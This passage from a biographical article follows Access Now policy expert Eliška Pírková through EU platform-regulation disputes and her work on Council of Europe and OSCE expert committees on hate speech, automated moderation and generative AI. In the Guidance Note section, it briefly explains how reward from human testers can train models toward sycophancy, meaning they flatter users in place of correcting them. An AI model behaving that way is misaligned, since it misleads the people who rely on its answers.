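The Commission had issued a recommendation on 18 October for a temporary system to coordinate national authorities until the DSA applied in full in February 2024. It urged member states to send large platforms removal orders under the Terrorist Content Regulation, including the one-hour, cross-border orders that Pírková had long opposed. Access Now argued that platforms would block lawful posts in advance to avoid liability. It cited reports that they were already wrongly removing Palestinian and other Arabic content under their anti-terrorism rules. Pírková said that anti-terrorism measures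 often had a racist bias and could silence people protesting against human rights abuses.

On 27 November, Breton replied to the coalition's letter, addressing "Ms Pírková" and the other signatories. He agreed that the DSA distinguishes illegal from harmful content, and that its purpose is to make platforms deal with systemic risks, not to classify individual posts. He conceded that the law might not set deadlines for his requests, but said the Commission was free to do so and platforms could ask for more time. He called this "normal administrative practice" and invited the groups to a roundtable.

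In January 2024 Access Now and ARTICLE 19 welcomed Commissioner Breton's assurances but objected to his explanation of the deadline. In their *Response to Commissioner Breton on civil society calls for a precise interpretation* (2024), they said it was not normal practice to demand an answer about problematic content within 24 hours while referring to the DSA's penalties. This was a stronger objection than their original one. A regulator has to be able to set deadlines for platforms to provide information, but threatening penalties in a public letter may lead them to delete too much. The two organisations also wanted a permanent, formal role for civil society, including groups from outside the EU, rather than just a roundtable.

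Breton wrote to X again on 12 August 2024, about far-right riots in the United Kingdom and an interview with Trump, then a presidential candidate. X's owner, Elon Musk, was due to stream the interview a few hours later. According to ARTICLE 19, Breton warned that the Commission could use any content inciting "violence, hate and racism" in its existing case against the company.

Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and EFF responded a week later in *Commissioner Breton needs to stop politicising the Digital Services Act*. They shared Breton's concern about racist violence, but said he had not shown how riots outside the EU created a systemic risk inside it, or why an interview with a major candidate needed "effective mitigation measures". They could not see what X could do about a future live interview without general monitoring or excessive restrictions. They asked the Commission for guidelines on the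 evidence needed to establish a systemic risk. In the accompanying Access Now release, Pírková said enforcement should follow evidence "rather than political sentiment".

Access Now had supported Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, and its position on Breton's warning to X three years later was consistent with that. Facebook had acted on posts Trump had already made, whereas Breton's warning concerned an interview that had not yet taken place.

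### Crises, courts and other laws

The archived profile links Pírková to other campaigns, but its short entries do not show what she wrote herself. On 29 November 2022, seven months after the dispute over the DSA's crisis mechanism, Access Now published a declaration of principles for social media platforms in times of crisis, intended to help them protect privacy, freedom of expression and access to information.

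Pírková and her two ECNL colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper that when a conflict escalates, platforms often invent new rules in a hurry and announce them in scattered blog posts and press releases, so users may not know what they can post. The three wanted platforms to explain any exceptional rules clearly, in all the languages of the EU's member states, and to give them an end date.

In February 2023 Access Now published comments in English and Spanish on UNESCO's draft guidelines for regulating digital platforms. It argued that the guidelines must focus on human rights "for everyone, everywhere". That month it also joined a call for the proposed European Media Freedom Act to protect the independence and variety of the media.

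After the Terrorist Content Regulation took effect, the campaign against it moved to the courts. On 9 November 2023, Access Now announced that a coalition had filed a complaint against the French decree implementing the regulation.

In February 2023, Access Now also welcomed the European Parliament's position on new EU rules for political advertising, but asked for stronger protections. A year later, with the rules approved, it predicted that they would not protect the European elections that June.

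On 13 January 2025 Access Now published a rule-of-law checklist for governments that want to regulate platforms. It proposed safeguards to help states hold large technology companies to account without damaging human rights or democracy. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, had published an earlier checklist in 2016, which Access Now and its partners quoted in their 2022 statement against the DSA's crisis mechanism.

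In February 2025 Access Now criticised the growing use of free-speech claims to shield incitement to hatred and violence. The last item on Pírková's profile, a post about digital threats to press freedom, appeared on 6 May 2025. Access Now has since archived the profile, and neither the profile nor her other biographies list a departure date or a later position.

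## Expert appointments and work on AI, 2020 to 2025

While she worked at Access Now, Pírková also advised two intergovernmental organisations. She sat on Council of Europe committees on hate speech and on generative AI, and contributed to an AI project run by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The Council of Europe appointed her to both committees as an independent expert, for her own expertise and not to represent a state, though the membership lists included her Access Now job title.

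### The committee on hate speech

The Committee of Experts on Combating Hate Speech was to draft a recommendation to the Council of Europe's member states. It answered to two permanent committees, one on discrimination and one on media. According to the Council of Europe's *Committees working on hate speech*, governments appointed ten of its 16 members, five through each permanent committee, and the Secretary General appointed the other six, who were independent experts. The committee met four times between September 2020 and October 2021.

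The Council of Europe's *Composition of the Committee of Experts on Combating Hate Speech* (2020) lists the other independent experts as Galina Arapova, a Russian media lawyer; Lawrence Early, formerly the senior legal adviser at the European Court of Human Rights; Federico Faloppa, a linguist; Nadejda Hriptievschi, from a Moldovan legal centre; and Sejal Parmar, a law lecturer. Some state representatives had similar backgrounds. Ukraine's representative worked for ARTICLE 19, and Austria and Ireland sent law professors.

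The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the resulting Recommendation on 20 May 2022. The text defines hate speech broadly, as expression that incites, promotes, spreads or justifies violence, hatred or discrimination against people because of characteristics such as religion, ethnic origin, disability or sexual orientation, or that denigrates them for such reasons. It asks states to match their response to the severity of the case.

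Criminal law is for the most serious hate speech, such as public incitement to genocide or violence. For less serious hate speech, a state can use civil or administrative law, which may let a victim sue for damages or a regulator fine a broadcaster. For speech that is offensive or harmful but not severe enough for the state to restrict under the European Convention on Human Rights, the Recommendation suggests counter-speech, education and dialogue.

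To decide how severe a case is, authorities should consider what the speaker said and intended, the speaker's status, the political situation, the size and nature of the audience, how the message spread, and how likely and imminent the harm is. A slur in a minister's speech after a week of riots is therefore more severe than the same slur shouted by one neighbour at another. Platforms should also match their response to the severity of a post and use alternatives to removal in milder cases.

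Graduated responses were consistent with Access Now's earlier criticism that the DSA proposal treated all illegal content alike. But sixteen people agreed on the text, so it is not evidence of Pírková's own position. It is also hard to apply at the scale of a social network. A moderator may have only the post, without the witnesses a judge can hear about the speaker and the audience, and the filters of 2020 were even less able to judge context.

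### Automated moderation and the OSCE project

Pírková and Eva Simon had written about the limits of such filters before the committee first met. They accepted the need for automation in Access Now's *Automation and illegal content*, published on 17 February 2020, and in their op-ed on terrorist content a month later. They agreed that platforms should remove child abuse material and stop Islamic State recruitment videos from spreading, but objected that the threat of fines for slow removal forced companies to rely on filters that often misread posts.

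In one of their examples, Ariana Grande streamed a benefit concert on her YouTube channel in 2017, and YouTube's filter shut down the stream for infringing her own copyright. Automated tools also removed thousands of YouTube videos from Syria that could have served as evidence of atrocities against civilians. These are arguably different kinds of mistake. The filter presumably recognised Grande's songs correctly and lacked only the information that she was allowed to perform them, whereas the Syrian videos required a judgment about why somebody had posted them.

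Pírková and Simon explained that the software looks for patterns similar to those in its training data. It can be very accurate when a pattern is consistent, but hate speech depends on meaning and intention, and every set of training examples contains some ambiguity. They concluded that automated judgments about hate speech would "always be fundamentally limited" and that nothing like superhuman intelligence was on the horizon. That forecast has held up poorly, as current language models interpret slang and irony far better than the filters of 2020 did, though a model examining a clip may still lack information about who uploaded it or why.

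EDRi republished the post nine days later as *Can we rely on machines making decisions for us on illegal content?* (2020). The new version omitted the line in favour of stopping Islamic State videos and instead opposed permanently deleting material that could be evidence of war crimes. The two positions are compatible if a platform hides such a video but keeps a copy for investigators.

Pírková was one of the experts on the OSCE project, run by the office of the OSCE Representative on Freedom of the Media. The Representative monitors press freedom and free expression in the organisation's participating states. In the OSCE video *Eliška Pírková explains the growing impact of AI on free speech*, from about May 2020, she discusses how the pandemic had made AI's effects on speech more visible. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter had sent many moderators home that March and were relying more on software.

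On 14 April 2021, the project held an OSCE *Expert workshop on hate speech* (2021). Teresa Ribeiro, the OSCE Representative, was to welcome the participants, and Pírková was to introduce the group's aims. The workshop's concept note has no named author, but Pírková may well have helped to draft it, since its criticism of automated tools includes "contextual blindness", a phrase she and Simon had used.

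The note focused on how moderation software can harm the people it is supposed to protect, and did not define hate speech. If the training data contain too little of a group's language, the software may miss abuse directed at that group and mistake the group's own conversations for abuse. The note cited Gomes, Antonialli and Dias Oliva (2019), who found that one system routinely rated drag queens as offensive as white supremacists. The system associated words such as "gay" and "lesbian" with high toxicity.

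The group wanted to recommend independent audits of moderation software, assessments of its effect on human rights before a platform uses it, and better remedies for people who suffer online hate. Its members wrote down more specific suggestions during the workshop. One proposed giving vetted researchers secure access to platforms' data, so that they could work like public health inspectors and publish regular reports. They could check whether platforms remove similar posts at the same rate for users from different groups. Ordinary transparency reports give only totals, so they can't be used to check this.

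There was already some evidence that outside testing works. Jigsaw, a Google company, had made Perspective, its tool for rating the toxicity of comments, relatively open to outsiders, who quickly found biases in it. Jigsaw revised the tool several times. Other participants wanted platforms to tell users when software had removed a post, which rule it had applied and how to appeal. One participant was not convinced that users needed to know whether a person or a machine had made the decision.

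The project's policy manual, *Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and freedom of expression* (Pirkova, Kettemann and colleagues, 2022), appeared in January 2022. The contributors included the legal scholars Matthias Kettemann and Martin Scheinin, as well as Marlena Wisniak, who later wrote the 2023 paper on impact assessments with Pírková. Lorna Woods, who had helped to develop the British "duty of care" that Pírková criticised in 2019, also contributed. Julia Haas of the OSCE was an editor. Pírková is listed first among the fourteen contributors, and her part most likely concerned content moderation, since she introduced the workshop on hate speech. The OSCE said on its page for the manual that it did not necessarily endorse the contributors' views.

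### Generative AI and the 2024 elections

By 2024 the debate had moved from software that sorted people's posts to software that could produce posts itself. About half the world's population was due to vote that year, and politicians, journalists and campaigners had warned that fake recordings and articles could mislead voters.

Access Now's article of 4 July 2024, *Generative AI and election disinformation: much ado about nothing?*, which is on Pírková's profile, argued that the worst predictions had not come true so far. In India, fake video and audio had spread widely during the election but did not seem to have changed many people's views. A year later, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) supported that judgment for 2024 as a whole, finding that the large effects predicted did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

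Pírková had by then joined the Council of Europe's new committee on generative AI and freedom of expression. The *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts* gave the committee from January 2024 to December 2025 to draft guidelines. Its 13 members had one vote each. The steering committee on media chose seven to represent member states, and the Secretary General again appointed six independent experts.

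The Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on the Impacts of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five independent experts besides Pírková: David Caswell, who develops automated forms of journalism; Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam; Murielle Popa-Fabre, a neuroscientist; Patricia Shaw, a consultant on AI ethics; and Maria Luisa Stasi of ARTICLE 19. Andrin Eichin, a Swiss official, chaired the committee. Popa-Fabre, Shaw and Iva Nenadić, who represented Croatia, drafted the text as rapporteurs.

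The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2024) lists Pírková among the participants for the first meeting, in April 2024. She also attended the second, in Strasbourg that October, according to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting (2024). The rapporteurs' working paper for that meeting included comments from some other members, whom the report does not name. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) records her apologies for the third meeting, in Paris in March 2025, and still lists her with Access Now. The committee finished the draft at its last meeting, on 15–16 October. The Council of Europe's account of the *4th meeting* (2025) names the chair and the rapporteurs but not the other members present.

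### The Guidance Note

The steering committee adopted the text in December 2025 as the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The note divides AI product development into three layers. At the foundation layer, a company trains a general model on a very large dataset in which English is overrepresented. At the tool layer, developers turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions, and add filters. At the product layer, they add features such as web search and a memory of past conversations.

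Problems can grow from one layer to the next. For instance, human testers at the tool layer reward answers they like, which can train a model to agree with people instead of correcting them, a tendency called sycophancy. A product that stores a user's opinions can then tailor this flattery more precisely to that user.

The committee began with the benefits of generative AI. People can use it to get simpler explanations of difficult material, turn speech into text or images into speech, and make art or parody without technical training. These benefits depend on the system working well in their own language.

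But millions of people using similar systems may come to express themselves in similar ways. The Guidance Note cites experiments in which participants came up with better individual product ideas with AI assistance, but the group's ideas became less varied, in one case by 41 per cent. This loss is hard for participants to notice because each sees only an improvement.

Attribution is another concern. A chatbot summarising a reporter's account of a bombing may leave out her name, attach it to a claim she never made, or invent a source. Readers then cannot tell where the information came from, and the reporter may lose her audience and her reputation. Somebody could also clone her voice to spread a false report. The committee thought people should be able to find out whether they are talking to a machine and whether anyone has impersonated them, and to have the impersonation removed.

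The committee took persuasion more seriously than Access Now's election article might suggest. It cited large experiments in which AI systems shifted people's political opinions, sometimes without their noticing. These findings do not contradict Simon and Altay, because an experiment can measure a change of opinion soon after a conversation, whereas a voter hears from parties, friends and the news for months. The committee also looked beyond single elections to people who rely on a chatbot for years and may lose practice in forming their own opinions.

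The remaining risks concern the media and the market. If people receive personalized summaries instead of reading the same newspapers, they have fewer facts in common, and newspapers have fewer readers to pay for their reporting. A few companies control much of the computing power and data behind the most general models, and some operate at all three layers. Users who cannot take their conversation history to a competitor have a reason to stay.

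The committee grouped its proposed measures under "observe", "assess", "enable" and "empower". It recommended that governments set up independent observatories with permanent facilities for testing AI systems, and publish the results. Governments should also require assessments of how a system affects freedom of expression, repeated throughout the system's life. These assessments should cover safety filters before developers introduce them, since a filter meant to block hate speech can also block a history lesson. Pírková and her ECNL colleagues had asked platforms to examine their safety measures in much the same way, but this similarity does not show that she wrote the committee's passage.

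Governments should also consider enabling users to move their data between products, and support public alternatives to commercial services. Schools should teach how generative AI works, starting in the primary years. People whose expression a system has unduly restricted should be able to get an explanation and evidence of how it works.

Some of the remedies are less convincing. One is to allow users to stop using a product, which most can do already. Another would let regulators suspend a product, without first getting a court order, until its provider corrects the problem. In 2023 Access Now and its partners told Breton that only an independent court should be able to restrict access to a platform. Suspending a chatbot that millions of people use to find information raises a similar question about free expression.

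The committee did not settle whether speech that someone produces with AI should receive the same legal protection as other speech. The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on the question. The Guidance Note suggests considering how much control the person had, how the system's designers shaped the result, and how closely the result reflects what the person meant to say. An essay that a student dictates and a chatbot tidies up would presumably have a stronger claim to protection than a thousand posts from an automated agent.

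The text is not binding. The public could comment on a draft in July and August 2025, as CADE's *The Council of Europe opens public consultation on AI* (2025) reported. The steering committee then revised the draft further before adopting it, partly to avoid "overly prescriptive language" and to allow for different national approaches, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2026).

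On 8 April 2026 the Ministers' Deputies, who act for the Committee of Ministers between its sessions, "took note" of the Guidance Note. They did not adopt it as a recommendation, although they adopted one on online safety that day, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers' Deputies on 8 April 2026* (2026). The Guidance Note therefore has less political weight than the 2022 Recommendation on hate speech, which the Committee of Ministers addressed to member states in its own name.
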